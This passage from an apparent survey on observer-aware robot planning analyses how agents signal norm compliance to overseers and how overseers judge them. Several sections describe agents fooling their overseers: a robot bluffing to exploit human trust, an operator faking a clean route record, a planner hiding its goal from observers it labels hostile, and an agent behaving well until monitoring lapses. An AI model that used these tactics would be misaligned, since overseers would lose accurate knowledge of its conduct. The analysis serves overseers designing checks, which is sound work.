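The way Taylor and colleagues score unseen movement also wouldn't work for norms. A stretch that the diner can't see adds nothing to the score, and the only loss is a missed chance to be clear. Suppose the restaurant forbids the robot to carry dirty plates past the buffet. Observer A sees the robot for 43 per cent of its route and correctly concludes that it is coming to her table, but she can't tell whether it passed the buffet during the other 57 per cent.

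### Agreeing on the routes in advance

Another approach leaves the observer much less to infer. Bernardini and colleagues consider a warehouse where robots enter at one point and drive to various destinations. A busy supervisor sees them only in the places that have sensors, and may start watching a robot at any moment. If it breaks down, she needs to know quickly which destination is still waiting. The planner therefore designs two things together: a route to each destination, with as little overlap between routes as the map and a cost budget allow, and a table for looking up the destination from a short sequence of observations.

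A set of routes is *s-legible* if any s observations in a row are enough for an observer to identify the destination. This requires that no route has s unseen steps in a row, and that no stretch of s steps on one route looks the same as a stretch on a route to a different destination. The planner tries to make s as small as possible.

Suppose the routes to two shelves share their first two corridors and then split. If the supervisor can see every corridor, she needs three observations to tell the routes apart, since the third comes after the fork. If the first corridor after the fork has no sensor on either route, both routes produce a blank there, and she needs four. Bernardini and colleagues turn the search for such routes into a standard problem about moving goods through a network at the lowest cost, for which efficient methods exist. They report that their techniques are as effective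 with partial observation as with full observation. They do not address how to present the table to a human supervisor.

The supervisor can be certain of a robot's destination because she knows that it follows one of the planned routes. If every planned route is permissible, the same assumption guarantees that no robot breaks a norm, and she needs no sensor readings to know this. If she doubts that a robot has kept to its route, she can use the table to detect a detour only when the detour produces a sequence that isn't in the table. The silent detour into C at the start produces no such sequence, so she can't detect it this way.

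The depot could still borrow half of the idea by agreeing with the trucks that they always go out by the long road and report from B2 and then B3. Any other record would then be a reason to ask questions. The manager would consider only the agreed trip and the possible breaches, instead of the fifteen permissible plans that match the notices. But ignoring the other permissible plans raises her probability of a breach, from 0.047 to 0.068 at β = 2, counting trips up to a cost of 7.2. The agreement helps her only if it also gives her some reason to believe that the trucks follow it.

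The studies of goals support part of the truck's approach. People draw conclusions about a robot from part of its path, and a robot that takes into account what they can see can help them draw the right ones. But the diners had no reason to think the robot was hiding anything, and they found out where it was going when it arrived. An observer who worries that an agent will break a norm may suspect it from the start and never learn whether she was right. To find out whether people respond to a cost gap as the planner assumes, an experimenter would have to tell them the rule, show them only the depot's record, vary the cost of the matching forbidden trip, and ask how likely the truck is to have broken the rule.

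## How can compliance be signalled when the outcomes of actions are uncertain?

The truck on the ring always reaches the place it drives to, so its planner can fix a whole trip in advance and predict which notices the depot will receive. Most robots can't rely on that, because grippers drop things and wheels slip. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent needs a policy that covers every situation it might reach. The observer then has to judge the policy from the single run she happens to see.

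Suppose the truck's unloading arm fails one time in ten. The truck keeps to the norm about C if its policy is to check the hold at T and try again when the package is still there. Without the check, the truck breaks the norm in a tenth of its runs, and its other runs look like those of a truck that checks, unless the check itself is visible. Even an observer who watches the truck all the way round the ring can't tell from one good run which policy it follows.

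Planners usually describe such problems as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each step brings a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later. The value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q* in every state.

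### Rewarding an agent for what its observer believes

In an ordinary MDP, it makes no difference to the agent what anybody thinks of it. In 2021, Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, changed this by letting the reward depend on the observer's belief. Their *observer-aware MDP* adds a list of types that the agent might be, such as its possible goals or intentions, and a model of how the observer updates her belief b about the type θ. In the version they mostly use, she follows Bayes' rule after each step:

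b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × T(s, a, s′) × π(a | s, θ), where π(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a | θ))

This is the same noisily rational observer model, but it is applied to one action at a time and uses the value of an action instead of the cost of a plan.

One example is a car approaching a crosswalk, where a pedestrian doesn't know whether the car has detected her. The car loses 1 point per time step at normal speed, 5 per time step at any other speed, and 1,000 for a collision, but a car that hasn't detected her ignores the collision penalty. A car designed only to save time could approach fast and brake late, and until it braked it would look like a car that hasn't detected her. If the reward instead depends on how close her belief is to the truth, the best policy is to brake at once and keep braking until the car stops. This resembles the problem of signalling compliance, since both types of car have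 the same goal of going down the road and differ only in whether they will stop.

Miura and Zilberstein assume that the observer only watches, sees every state and action, and reasons in a way the agent knows. Without these assumptions, each party would have to model the other, which is far harder to compute. Even with them, deciding whether a policy of a given value exists within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. On some of their small test problems, an exact search exceeded its limit of 60 minutes or 2 gigabytes of memory. A sampling method did better than the policy that ignores the observer on every task except one, where that policy was already the best.

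*Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, a later paper by Miura and Zilberstein (2024), also lets the agent send messages. The observer assumes that an agent sends true messages with one fixed probability and false ones with another. Suppose those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, and the observer thinks a robot is equally likely to be a thief or harmless. If the robot announces that it isn't a thief, the observer's estimate of the probability that it is one drops from 0.50 to 0.11. But if the observer believes a thief would make the announcement as readily as a harmless robot, the estimate stays at 0.50. Rani and colleagues make the same point, arguing that a robot's claim to mean no harm won't calm a person who thinks it wants to hurt them, and that it has to show its intentions through actions that involve a sacrifice.

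### When the observer sees only part of a run

Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, drop the assumption that the observer sees everything. She receives an observation o with probability O(o | a, s′), which may be "nothing seen". She keeps a belief about the state and updates it by adding up all the ways the agent could have got there:

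b′(s′) ∝ Σ O(o | a, s′) × T(s, a, s′) × π(a | s) × b(s)

The sum is over every previous state s and action a, and π is the policy she expects the agent to follow. The agent knows the true state and which observations she received, so it can track her belief and influence it. She wants to know the value of a *target variable*, φ(s, a, s′), which depends on the latest step and can therefore change during the run.

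In their test mazes, the observer can see only certain cells. One agent walks to a visible cell on the side of its goal and returns to it several times before going out of sight towards the goal. When the observer detects the agent in visible cells only half the time, the agent takes a longer path through more visible cells. In a smaller maze, the agent avoids a visible cell that an agent heading for the middle goal would probably pass through. The observer sees nobody there, so she thinks it less likely that the agent is heading for the middle goal.

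Lepers and colleagues apply their framework to goals and to predictions of the next move. They don't apply it to norms, but two additions make that possible. The first is a mark n in the state, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 for good when the agent breaks the norm. The second is a hidden type κ that stays fixed throughout the run, either careful or careless, with a different expected policy for each. The target variable is then simply φ = n′, the value of the mark after the step, and the observer's probability that the agent has broken the norm is

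M = Σ b(s, κ, n = 1)

summed over all states s and both types. The designer can subtract λ × M from the task reward, where λ sets how much efficiency the agent gives up to reduce suspicion. To impose the probability bound instead, she can add a very large penalty whenever M exceeds ε.

If the depot thinks the truck with the unreliable arm is as likely to check its hold as not, the probability of a breach is 0.05 before any record arrives. A scale at C raises an alarm when a loaded truck crosses, but it misses half of them. If no alarm comes, the probability falls to 0.026, or to 0.013 if the truck crosses slowly enough for the scale to take two independent readings, provided that a careless truck would cross just as slowly. Like the agent in the maze, the truck gains by spending longer where a sensor might detect it.

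The depot learns much less about whether the truck is careless. One silent reading lowers that probability only from 0.50 to 0.49, because a careless truck also triggers no alarm on 95 per cent of its trips. Tomorrow's trip is therefore almost as risky as today's was. When outcomes are uncertain, a good record can show that one run almost certainly complied but leave doubt about the policy that produced it.

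### Contracts and mistrust

The most direct treatment of norms in an MDP is Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan's paper on low-trust environments, which introduced the example of the cleaning robot and the safe. In that paper, a *normative contract* is a pair (sᵢ, aᵢ), meaning that the agent must not take action aᵢ in state sᵢ. For the cleaning robot, the state could be standing at the safe and the action taking its contents. For the truck, one contract would forbid driving from D to C while loaded, and another would forbid driving from T to C while loaded.

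A contract of this kind forbids actions, so it can't directly forbid an outcome. If a robot might slip and knock over a vase, the designer has to forbid every move that risks this. A target variable can record the accident itself, because its value also depends on the state that follows the action.

The measure of trust builds on *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023), which equates a person's trust with the likelihood she gives to the agent's fulfilling a contract, given her beliefs about the agent. Rani and colleagues define mistrust as the reverse:

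M(Cᵢ) = Σ P(Cᵢ broken | π) × P(π)

The sum covers every policy π that the agent might be following, and P(π) is how likely the observer thinks that policy is. The first factor is the discounted number of times the policy takes the forbidden action in the forbidden state. This is easy to compute, but it isn't a probability, since a policy that robs the safe twice can count for nearly double one that robs it once. M also adds up the mistrust over all contracts, so two contracts that the observer thinks the agent will break with a probability of 0.6 each give a total of 1.2. With more than one contract or repeated breaches, M is therefore a score for comparing policies, and a threshold such as ε = 0.03 would no longer be a limit on the probability of a breach.

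A signalling policy has to lower the observer's mistrust on average, but the printed formula for her average mistrust after a run has a mistake. For each run τ, it multiplies the chance that a policy breaks a contract, the chance that the policy produces the run, and the observer's prior for the policy, then adds up the products. It should also divide by the overall probability of the run, as Bayes' rule requires, and weight each run by its probability under the agent's own policy.

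Suppose the owner thinks the robot is equally likely to rob the safe by the front stairs, rob it by the back stairs, or clean the floor, so her mistrust is 2/3. If the printed sum covers all three runs, it is 2/3 whatever the robot does, and no policy could signal compliance. If it covers only the runs that the robot's policy can produce, the sum is 1/3 for a robot that goes up the front stairs and robs the safe, which would count as a successful signal.

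The definition that Rani and colleagues presumably intended is

M(τ) = Σ M(π′) × P(τ | π′) × P(π′) / Σ P(τ | π′) × P(π′)

where M(π′) is the extent to which policy π′ breaks contracts and both sums run over the policies π′. A policy π signals if the average of M(τ), weighted by P(τ | π), is below the starting level. The thief on the front stairs then raises the owner's mistrust from 2/3 to 1, and the cleaner lowers it to 0.

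The weights matter because an observer who follows Bayes' rule can't expect her own mistrust to fall. By her own estimate, the runs that would reassure her are exactly offset, on average, by the runs that would alarm her. An agent lowers her mistrust on average only if it behaves differently from what she expects.

### Giving up the chance to break the norm

Searching all policies for one that signals compliance would be hard, so Rani and colleagues work out two particular strategies. Both start from an imaginary violator that gets a positive reward for each breach of a contract and nothing for anything else. The value to this violator of taking action a in state s, written Qᵥ(s, a), is zero exactly when no breach can happen now or later.

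*Preemptive commitment* means reaching a situation from which the agent can no longer break any contract. The cleaning robot could lock the door to the room with the safe. Rani and colleagues compare this to a person who puts down a weapon when the police ask. To produce such behaviour, they replace the agent's own reward Rₐ with

R(s, a) = Rₐ(s, a) if Qᵥ(s, a) = 0, and R⁻ otherwise

where R⁻ is a penalty. The agent keeps paying it until a breach has become impossible, so it gets to that point as soon as it can, and only then turns to its ordinary task.

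By their first theorem, the optimal policy under this reward is a signalling policy if the agent has some chance of reaching, in a finite number of steps, a state and action for which Qᵥ is zero. Often the agent has no such chance. If it can get from every state to every other state, it can always go back and break the norm. A designer can test whether commitment is possible by solving the modified MDP. If commitment is impossible, the MDP's value stays at R⁻/(1 − γ), the level of a permanent penalty.

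The truck example shows that the theorem needs a further condition. If the truck can't reload the package, it can't commit a breach after unloading it at T. The route to T through C takes two legs, and the other takes three. Carrying the package through C is a breach, but the formula applies the same R⁻ to that as to any other leg driven with the package on board. The optimal policy is therefore to carry the package through C, because the truck can then unload it one leg sooner. The same thing could happen with any norm that an agent can break only once, such as a norm against smashing the only vase in a room.

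Removing the forbidden actions from the agent's options before solving the modified MDP would fix this. The truck would then take the long road, unload and return through C, as the norm permits.

### Moving away from what the observer wants to protect

*Legible avoidance* doesn't require a door. At each step the agent takes the action that the violator would value least:

π(s) = argmin Qᵥ(s, a)

An observer who expects noisily rational behaviour thinks a violator would be least likely to take this action. Showing avoidance requires only that the observer know what the agent must not do, whereas making a goal legible requires a list of candidate goals.

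A robot that followed this rule strictly might spend the day in the far corner of the house. Rani and colleagues therefore look for the policy that minimises the sum of Qᵥ(s, π(s)) over all states, subject to the designer's minimum task value:

V(s₀) ≥ ℓ

where V(s₀) is the value of the agent's own task from the start, and ℓ is that minimum. (The paper's formal definition minimises the negative of that sum, which would make the robot behave like a thief, but its text and its program have the right sign.) Every state counts equally in the sum, so a state that the robot enters once in a thousand runs matters as much as the one it starts in.

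The second theorem states that legible avoidance is a signalling policy for at least one threshold. The proof sets ℓ to zero, so the robot doesn't have to do any of its work. The theorem therefore guarantees little about the thresholds a customer would choose.

Rani and colleagues compute the policy with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record whether the policy chooses each action in each state. According to the third theorem, the program's solution is an optimal avoidance policy. But the program as printed also limits the discounted number of times that the robot takes any one action in any one state to 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot's first move fails one time in five and leaves it where it was. Trying again after each failure brings this number to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2), or about 1.22,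 which breaks the limit and rules out the policy. A limit of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, would be high enough.

The benchmarks wouldn't have revealed this problem. Rani and colleagues used eight grids of 25 to 112 cells, and every move on them succeeded, so the results contain no evidence about uncertain outcomes. They do show how much slower avoidance is to compute. These are the solver times in seconds for four of the grids, with avoidance run at thresholds of 0, 4 and 8:

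| Grid | Optimal behaviour | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 14 × 8 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.63 to 3.06 |
| Safe room, 12 × 8 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.73 to 2.08 |
| Puddle grid, 6 × 6 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.14 to 24.43 |
| Simple grid, 5 × 5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2.28 to 16.77 |

Rani and colleagues describe avoidance as one to three orders of magnitude slower, but on the smallest grid the slowest setting took several thousand times as long as the others. Grid size did not reliably predict solving time, since the 6 × 6 puddle grid took up to 24 seconds and the 10 × 10 version never took more than a quarter of a second. The solver found no way to commit on the puddle and simple grids, however quickly it finished, because they have no door.

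### Why locking the door can look worse

Both strategies use Qᵥ. Under avoidance, the agent considers one step at a time and never makes a suspicious move now so that it can make a convincing one later. Under commitment, it makes that trade whenever the door is near the safe.

A small example with invented numbers makes the difference visible. A robot stands four steps from a safe, and a switch two steps from the safe closes the door for good. The owner thinks the robot is equally likely to be a thief or harmless. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief, γ is 0.9 and β is 10. At each step the robot can move towards the safe or away from it, and at the switch it can also close the door. A harmless robot, in her view, picks any of its options with equal probability. Her probability that the robot is a thief then develops as follows:

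| After | Robot that goes to close the door | Robot that moves away |
|---|---|---|
| the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one step | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| two steps | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| three steps | 0.002 | 0.10 |

The closed door is by far the stronger evidence, because a thief would almost never shut itself out. But before the robot can close the door, it has to look more and more like a thief. If the owner stops any robot she thinks is at least 70 per cent likely to be a thief, she will stop this one at the switch, just before it closes the door.

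Rani and colleagues tested how people react, using 30 participants recruited online. They asked each participant to imagine protecting a valuable item as the caretaker of some workspaces, where an unknown person with unknown intentions had sent in a robot. Participants watched simulations of a cleaner, a delivery robot and a collector, and could stop any of them. Each participant saw one robot behave optimally for its task, one commit preemptively and one practise legible avoidance, but which robot showed which behaviour varied between participants. None of the robots was trying to harm the item. Participants then rated each robot from 1 to 7.

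The last column of the table lists the pairwise differences that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter to account for the number of comparisons.

| Measure | Optimal | Commitment | Avoidance | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to harm the item | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 | avoidance below both |
| Hiding its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 | avoidance below both |
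| Predictability | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 | avoidance above both |
| Reliability | 5.37 | 4.90 | 5.73 | avoidance above commitment |
| Following the rules | 5.67 | 5.20 | 5.90 | none |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 | none |
| Participants who stopped the robot | 13.33% | 26.67% | 6.67% | not tested |

Avoidance made people less inclined to think that the robot meant harm, as intended, but commitment didn't. People suspected the robot that committed, by giving up its chance to do harm, about as much as the one that behaved optimally and made no effort to reassure them. Eight of the 30 people stopped the robot that committed, compared with four for optimal behaviour and two for avoidance.

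Rani and colleagues suggest that people stopped the committing robot because its path took it closer to the valuable item. They compare the robot to someone who looks threatening while trying to dispose of a dangerous object. This fits the example with the switch. The explanation would be easy to check by recording whether people pressed stop before or after the door closed, but the paper doesn't report this. If many pressed it afterwards, the robot's approach to the item couldn't be the whole explanation. Those people might not have realised that the robot couldn't open the door again, or they might have taken the closing itself for tampering.

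Eight people stopped the committing robot and two stopped the avoiding one, but this difference may also be due to chance. An exact test for paired answers gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many of those two people also stopped the committing robot, which the paper doesn't report. The same correction for three comparisons raises even the lower value to 0.09.

The paper concludes that participants consistently rated avoidance as "more predictable, reliable, and rule-compliant", but its corrected tests fully support only the first of these. For reliability, avoidance did better than commitment but not significantly better than optimal behaviour, and for following the rules no pair differed significantly. The text also claims that people could predict the robot's next action significantly better with avoidance than with either alternative. However, the paper's table gives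 a corrected p-value of 1.000 for the comparison with optimal behaviour, although the ratings were 5.70 and 5.07. The gap is large enough that the p-value may well be a misprint, but as printed it contradicts the text.

Only one of Rani and colleagues' five hypotheses passed a statistical test, the prediction that avoidance would seem more open about the robot's intentions than commitment would. The predictions about overall trust, clarity and safety failed. They count the fifth hypothesis, that people would not stop a robot until it began to do damage, as supported because most participants let the robots continue. But no robot did any damage, so the study couldn't show what people do when one starts. Participants stopped harmless robots in 14 of 90 viewings.

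Trust was also not very low to begin with. The robot that did nothing to reassure people scored 4.70 out of 7 for overall trust and 2.40 for intent to harm. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low and that people might be more cautious if a breach could be catastrophic. An owner who feared for her safe might react much more strongly to a robot heading for the door, or be much more relieved once the door was shut.

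### An average and a limit

A policy can lower the owner's mistrust on average and still fail because she sometimes stops the robot. Suppose her mistrust starts at 0.5. In nine runs out of ten, the robot closes the door and her mistrust falls to 0.05. In the tenth, the door jams while the robot is standing beside it, and her mistrust rises to 0.9. The average is 0.135, so the policy signals compliance by a wide margin. But if she stops the robot whenever her mistrust exceeds 0.8, she stops it in one run out of ten.

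A bound on the probability of a breach avoids this if it applies to each run, not just on average. But a strict bound may be impossible to meet when outcomes are uncertain, because bad luck can make any agent look guilty. So a designer could allow the overseer's mistrust to exceed ε in, say, at most one run in a hundred. The bound also has to hold whenever the overseer can intervene. Mistrust of the robot that goes to close the door ends at 0.002, which would satisfy almost any overseer, but it has to pass through 0.71 first.

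This approach is hardest to use with the least trusting overseers. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) models a supervisor who, when she trusts a robot less, watches it more often and stops an unexpected plan sooner. Over a series of tasks, the robot can begin with plans that she expects or that it explains to her, which take more effort. Once she trusts it, it can use plans that take less effort but surprise her more. By that reasoning, a robot should start with avoidance and leave the walk to the door until the owner is willing to let it finish, although by then she needs the reassurance less.

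The study's participants watched every move, and the formula for mistrust takes the whole run τ as its evidence. For an owner who is out of the house, τ would have to be replaced by whatever record she finds when she gets home. A detour around the safe leaves no trace unless a camera covers it. If the robot instead closes a door that it can't open, the door is still closed when she returns. If the lock also recorded the time, and the robot couldn't have reached the safe and returned to the door by then, she could rule out a theft without having watched the robot. Closing the door, which did worse when people were watching, might then be the better strategy, but no participant had to judge a robot from the traces it left.

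## When does the signal mislead the observer or distort the agent's conduct?

Two notices from the ring road are weaker evidence than a closed door with a timed lock. A truck that took the package through C could also have left both notices by driving two extra legs. The cost test assumes that nobody would pay for those legs, but some operators might if the breach and the clean record are worth enough to them.

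### When a fake is worth its price

Economists call this a signalling game. One party knows something about itself and can send a costly signal, and the other sees only the signal. In "Job Market Signaling" (1973), Michael Spence imagined employers who can't tell productive workers from less productive ones. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less productive one 1. A unit of education costs the productive worker 0.5 and the less productive one 1, and it makes neither more productive. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everybody else.

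Employers pay any worker 1 more for reaching education level y. Reaching it costs a less productive worker y, so she doesn't study if y is above 1. It costs a productive worker y/2, so he studies if y is below 2. If employers set y between 1 and 2, education separates the two groups. If they set it below 1, everyone studies, so employers can't tell the groups apart. A signal is therefore informative only if the senders it should screen out would lose more than they gain by faking it.

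On the ring, suppose the depot renews a truck's contract only if the record is "B2, then B3". The renewal is worth 5 to the operator, in the same units as the legs. An honest operator pays 0.2 for the notices and keeps the contract. Suppose also that a rival firm offers operators a bribe of 3 to bring the package through C, where the firm can photograph the label. The table shows what each option is worth, excluding the delivery fee.

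| Operator's situation | Breach, no notices (cost 4) | Breach, clean record (cost 7.2) | Compliance, clean record (cost 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, contract worth 5 | −4 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Bribe of 3, contract worth 5 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bribe of 3, contract worth 2 | −1 | −2.2 | −3.2 |

Without a bribe, the operator has no reason to fake compliance, because faking takes two more legs than complying and earns the same contract. With a bribe of 3 and a valuable contract, faking is the best option. Faking beats compliance whenever the bribe exceeds the extra cost of 2, so a clean record is reliable only while a breach is worth no more than that. In the last row, the operator takes the bribe and leaves a record that reveals the breach. Raising the depot's reward for a clean record gives a bribed operator more reason to fake one.

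An observer who thinks that operators care only about fuel would badly underestimate the chance that a bribed operator commits a breach. At β = 2, with one plan of each kind, she puts that probability at 0.018. Subtracting the bribe from the cost of the forbidden trip changes the cost gap from 2 to −1, and the same formula then gives 0.88. Suppose instead that she thinks one operator in ten has taken a bribe and the other nine comply, but doesn't know which is which. All ten leave the same record, so after reading it she should still think a breach 10 per cent likely.

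One remedy is to add the value of the breach to the required gap. The ring has a gap of only 2, and a bound of 0.03 already requires 1.74 of it, so two notices are enough only against bribes of up to 0.26. A scale at C would avoid the problem. Without one, somebody has to guess what a breach might be worth to an operator.

The contract also makes the record weaker evidence of the commitment that Grastien and colleagues want it to show. An operator without a bribe who doesn't care about the norm will still comply if the contract is worth more than 1.2, the difference in cost between the clean trip and the cheapest breach.

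### Observers who expect no strategy

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied a similar mistake with a person and a robot setting a table. In each of two rounds, either can bring up to two plates, though not both at once. Each plate on the table at the end gives each a reward of 1. Carrying u plates subtracts θu² from the robot's reward, where θ is a number only the robot knows.

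The second plate adds 3θ to the robot's effort, so a straightforward robot brings two plates if θ is below 1/3. This robot's θ is 0.2, so if it were straightforward, it would bring four plates over the two rounds. Instead it brings one and stops. A person who trusts it to be straightforward concludes that carrying must be hard for it, and fetches two plates herself. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, hers falls from 4 to 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

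Knowing that robots bluff doesn't always protect a person from being misled. If she starts out confident that carrying is easy for the robot, seeing it carry a single plate won't change her mind, so bluffing doesn't benefit the robot and it brings all four. But if she considers every θ up to 1.5 equally likely, the bluff works on her as well. She needs to know something about how hard carrying really is for the robot, just as the depot manager needs to know something about bribes.

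Losey and Sadigh also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pendulum together with a robot. The robot sometimes unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the volunteers more involved, and this worked. On a seven-point scale, they felt they understood this robot about as well as one that always helped (5.05 against 5.45, not a significant difference). But they rated it much lower on wanting to keep the pendulum upright, although that was its goal. Ten people are too few to settle much, but their confidence was clearly a poor guide to whether they had understood the robot.

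A record can also mislead when people manage their own reputations. Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *Taking others for granted*, asked 99 people to play a messenger on the way to a work meeting. A computer-controlled character wanted them to drop off an item, and its face showed how much it trusted them. They could deliver visibly and miss the meeting, deliver unseen and miss part of it, or skip the delivery, visibly or unseen, and arrive earlier. They delivered in 77 per cent of cases when trust was low and 79 per cent when it was medium, but in only 50 per cent when the character already trusted them.

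Participants also responded to how stubborn the character was, delivering in 79 per cent of cases for one who changed its mind easily and in 63 per cent for one who never did. In the model that Btesh and colleagues fitted to these choices, people try to close the gap between what the observer believes about them and what they want the observer to believe. Once the gap has closed, or if nothing can close it, they do what is convenient for them.

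Nobody's pay depended on these choices, and a robot may not share people's motives. But a designer could easily give it similar ones by rewarding it for reaching a certain level of trust. Its good record would then reduce its required gap just as its conduct got worse. The depot can protect itself by continuing to check some trips, no matter how good the record looks.

### How often to look

*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) works out how many checks are enough. In its example, a robot has to bring an employee a coffee and a parcel. It can make two journeys, at a cost of 17.80 including planning, or carry both on one tray, at a cost of 13.54. Some supervisors think the tray is unsafe because the coffee might spill on the parcel. If such a supervisor sees the robot load the tray, they will stop it, and the failed job has a cost to the robot of 26.54.

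If she always watches, the robot makes two journeys and her time is wasted. If she never watches, it uses the tray. Whichever of these she settles on, one side would do better to change, so the game has no equilibrium in which both stick to a single choice. Sengupta and colleagues have her commit to watching a certain share of the time instead. The tray saves the robot 4.26 when she isn't watching and costs it 8.74 extra when she is, so two journeys are the better choice if she watches more than this share:

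4.26 / (4.26 + 8.74) ≈ 0.33

She could also read the robot's plan before it starts. The robot loses less if she rejects the tray at that stage, so she would have to read about 43 per cent of the plans. Reading still has a far lower cost overall, because each plan costs her 0.95 to read and each whole delivery costs 8 to watch. This works only if the robot never shows her one plan and carries out another, as Sengupta and colleagues assume. A bribed operator would do that, so the depot would have to watch the square.

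In their study, 32 graduate students divided an hour between watching the robot and paid marking. The best share of time to spend watching was 0.327. In the first of five rounds, five students came close to it, 18 watched more than they needed to, and nine watched too little, which let the robot take the risky plan. Most moved towards the best share with practice. But a group of 15 who did well on average kept changing their share, and sometimes lost heavily after cutting it too far.

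If the supervisor watches often enough, the robot behaves and she never catches it misbehaving, so each check looks like a waste and she is tempted to check less. The remedy also works only if the robot knows how often she will watch and believes that she will keep to it. Sengupta and colleagues treat each job as a single encounter, so their analysis leaves out a robot that behaves well for a month to get her to stop watching.

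Checks and notices work much better together than apart. In the earlier example, the operator is offered a bribe of 3 and has a contract worth 5, which we now assume it loses if a guard sees a loaded truck in C. If the depot kept no records, the breach would bring the operator 4 (the bribe plus the leg it saves), so a guard would have to be there on more than 80 per cent of trips to deter it. If the depot insists on both notices, the operator must also pay for a faked record and gains only 1, so a guard is needed on just over 20 per cent of trips. The visits must be unpredictable, and they deter only an operator who still wants the contract. With a bribe above 3.8, the operator would do better to give up the contract and drive straight through C.

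### One observer reassured, another misled

An agent with several observers can choose what each of them sees. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) give each observer a visible region and a weight between −1 and 1. The planner looks for a path that reveals the robot's goal to observers with positive weights and conceals it from those with negative weights. The robot can conceal its goal by heading for a decoy or staying out of sight.

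In one test with four observers, the planner found a path that gave the friendly ones some information and stayed out of the hostile ones' view until close to the goal. The trade-off is harder where two observers see the same stretch, because the weight that is larger in magnitude then determines the robot's path. When a hostile observer with weight −1 shared a stretch with a friendly one at 0.25, the robot headed for the decoy in front of both, misleading the friendly observer in order to mislead the hostile one.

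The method can also serve dishonest ends, because whoever sets the weights decides which observers count as hostile. A bribed operator could mark the depot as hostile by giving it a weight of −1. For now the danger is mostly theoretical. Yammanuru and colleagues used simulated observers that guessed the agent's goal, not whether it complied, and their planner knew exactly what each observer could see. An operator who doesn't know where the cameras are can't tailor the route as precisely.

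Each of these observers also reasons alone. Sharing what they see would help, but Yammanuru and colleagues leave that to future work. On the ring, suppose a resident of C writes down when trucks come through, and the notices from B2 and B3 also include times. Her notebook then works like the gate at C and raises the gap from 2 to 3, so an operator offered a bribe of 3 no longer gains by faking the record. But someone has to collect the notebook, and the rival firm could bribe the resident too.

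### A mechanic who refuses needed repairs

Even an agent that wants to do right can do harm by trying to avoid suspicion. "Bad Reputation" (2003), by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, illustrates this with a car mechanic. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and the motorists can't tell which. A good mechanic wants every car to get the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. New customers can find out which repairs the mechanic has done, but not which ones the cars needed.

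Suppose that motorists think a mechanic is bad with a probability of 10 per cent. A good mechanic replaces an engine half the time and a bad one always does, so after one replacement the probability is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

Further consecutive replacements raise the probability that the mechanic is bad to 31, 47 and then 64 per cent, even if every one of those cars needed a new engine. A single tune-up would bring it down to zero, because a bad mechanic never does one.

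Suppose that the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist and the wrong one −3. If good mechanics are honest, it is worth bringing in her car as long as the probability that this mechanic is bad is at most 50 per cent. At 47 per cent, a good mechanic who replaced one more engine would lose all his future customers, while a tune-up would show that he is good. If he cares enough about the future, he does the tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine. Motorists can foresee this, so they expect the right repair only half the time from either kind of mechanic and stay away even at 47 per cent.

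The replacement before it, which takes him from 31 to 47 per cent, is therefore just as damaging. The same reasoning applies at 31 per cent, at 18 and at 10, and in the end nobody brings him a car. Ely and Välimäki prove that the more a good mechanic cares about the future, the closer his benefit from the business gets to zero. A concern for reputation improves behaviour in most economic models, but here it destroys a business that would have served both sides, because the right repair is sometimes the one that a bad mechanic always makes.

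The truck is in the same position if its norm has an exception. Suppose it may take the package through C in a medical emergency, which happens on one trip in twenty, and that a tenth of trucks always go through C. One justified crossing would raise the depot's suspicion from 10 to 69 per cent, and the rise would be larger if emergencies were rarer. If the depot withdraws any truck it thinks is probably bad, even an operator who cares only about patients may send the medicine by the long road, to keep the truck available for later emergencies. This goes beyond the moral objection that a duty to look good may conflict with doing right, because here the overseer's own rule creates the conflict.

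An observer who deals with the same agent repeatedly has a remedy. Ely and Välimäki's motorists each come once, so none of them has a reason to take a risk to help later customers learn about the mechanic. A taxi company could promise the mechanic ten cars before it judged him. The chance that all ten would need new engines is only 1 in 1,024, so a good mechanic could be honest with little risk of looking like a bad one. A bad mechanic would replace about five sound engines in the meantime. A taxi company might accept that, but a depot can't let a truck carry explosives through a crowded square ten times to find out whether it can be trusted. The depot needs independent evidence of each emergency, such as the hospital's call, so that the crossing itself doesn't arouse suspicion.

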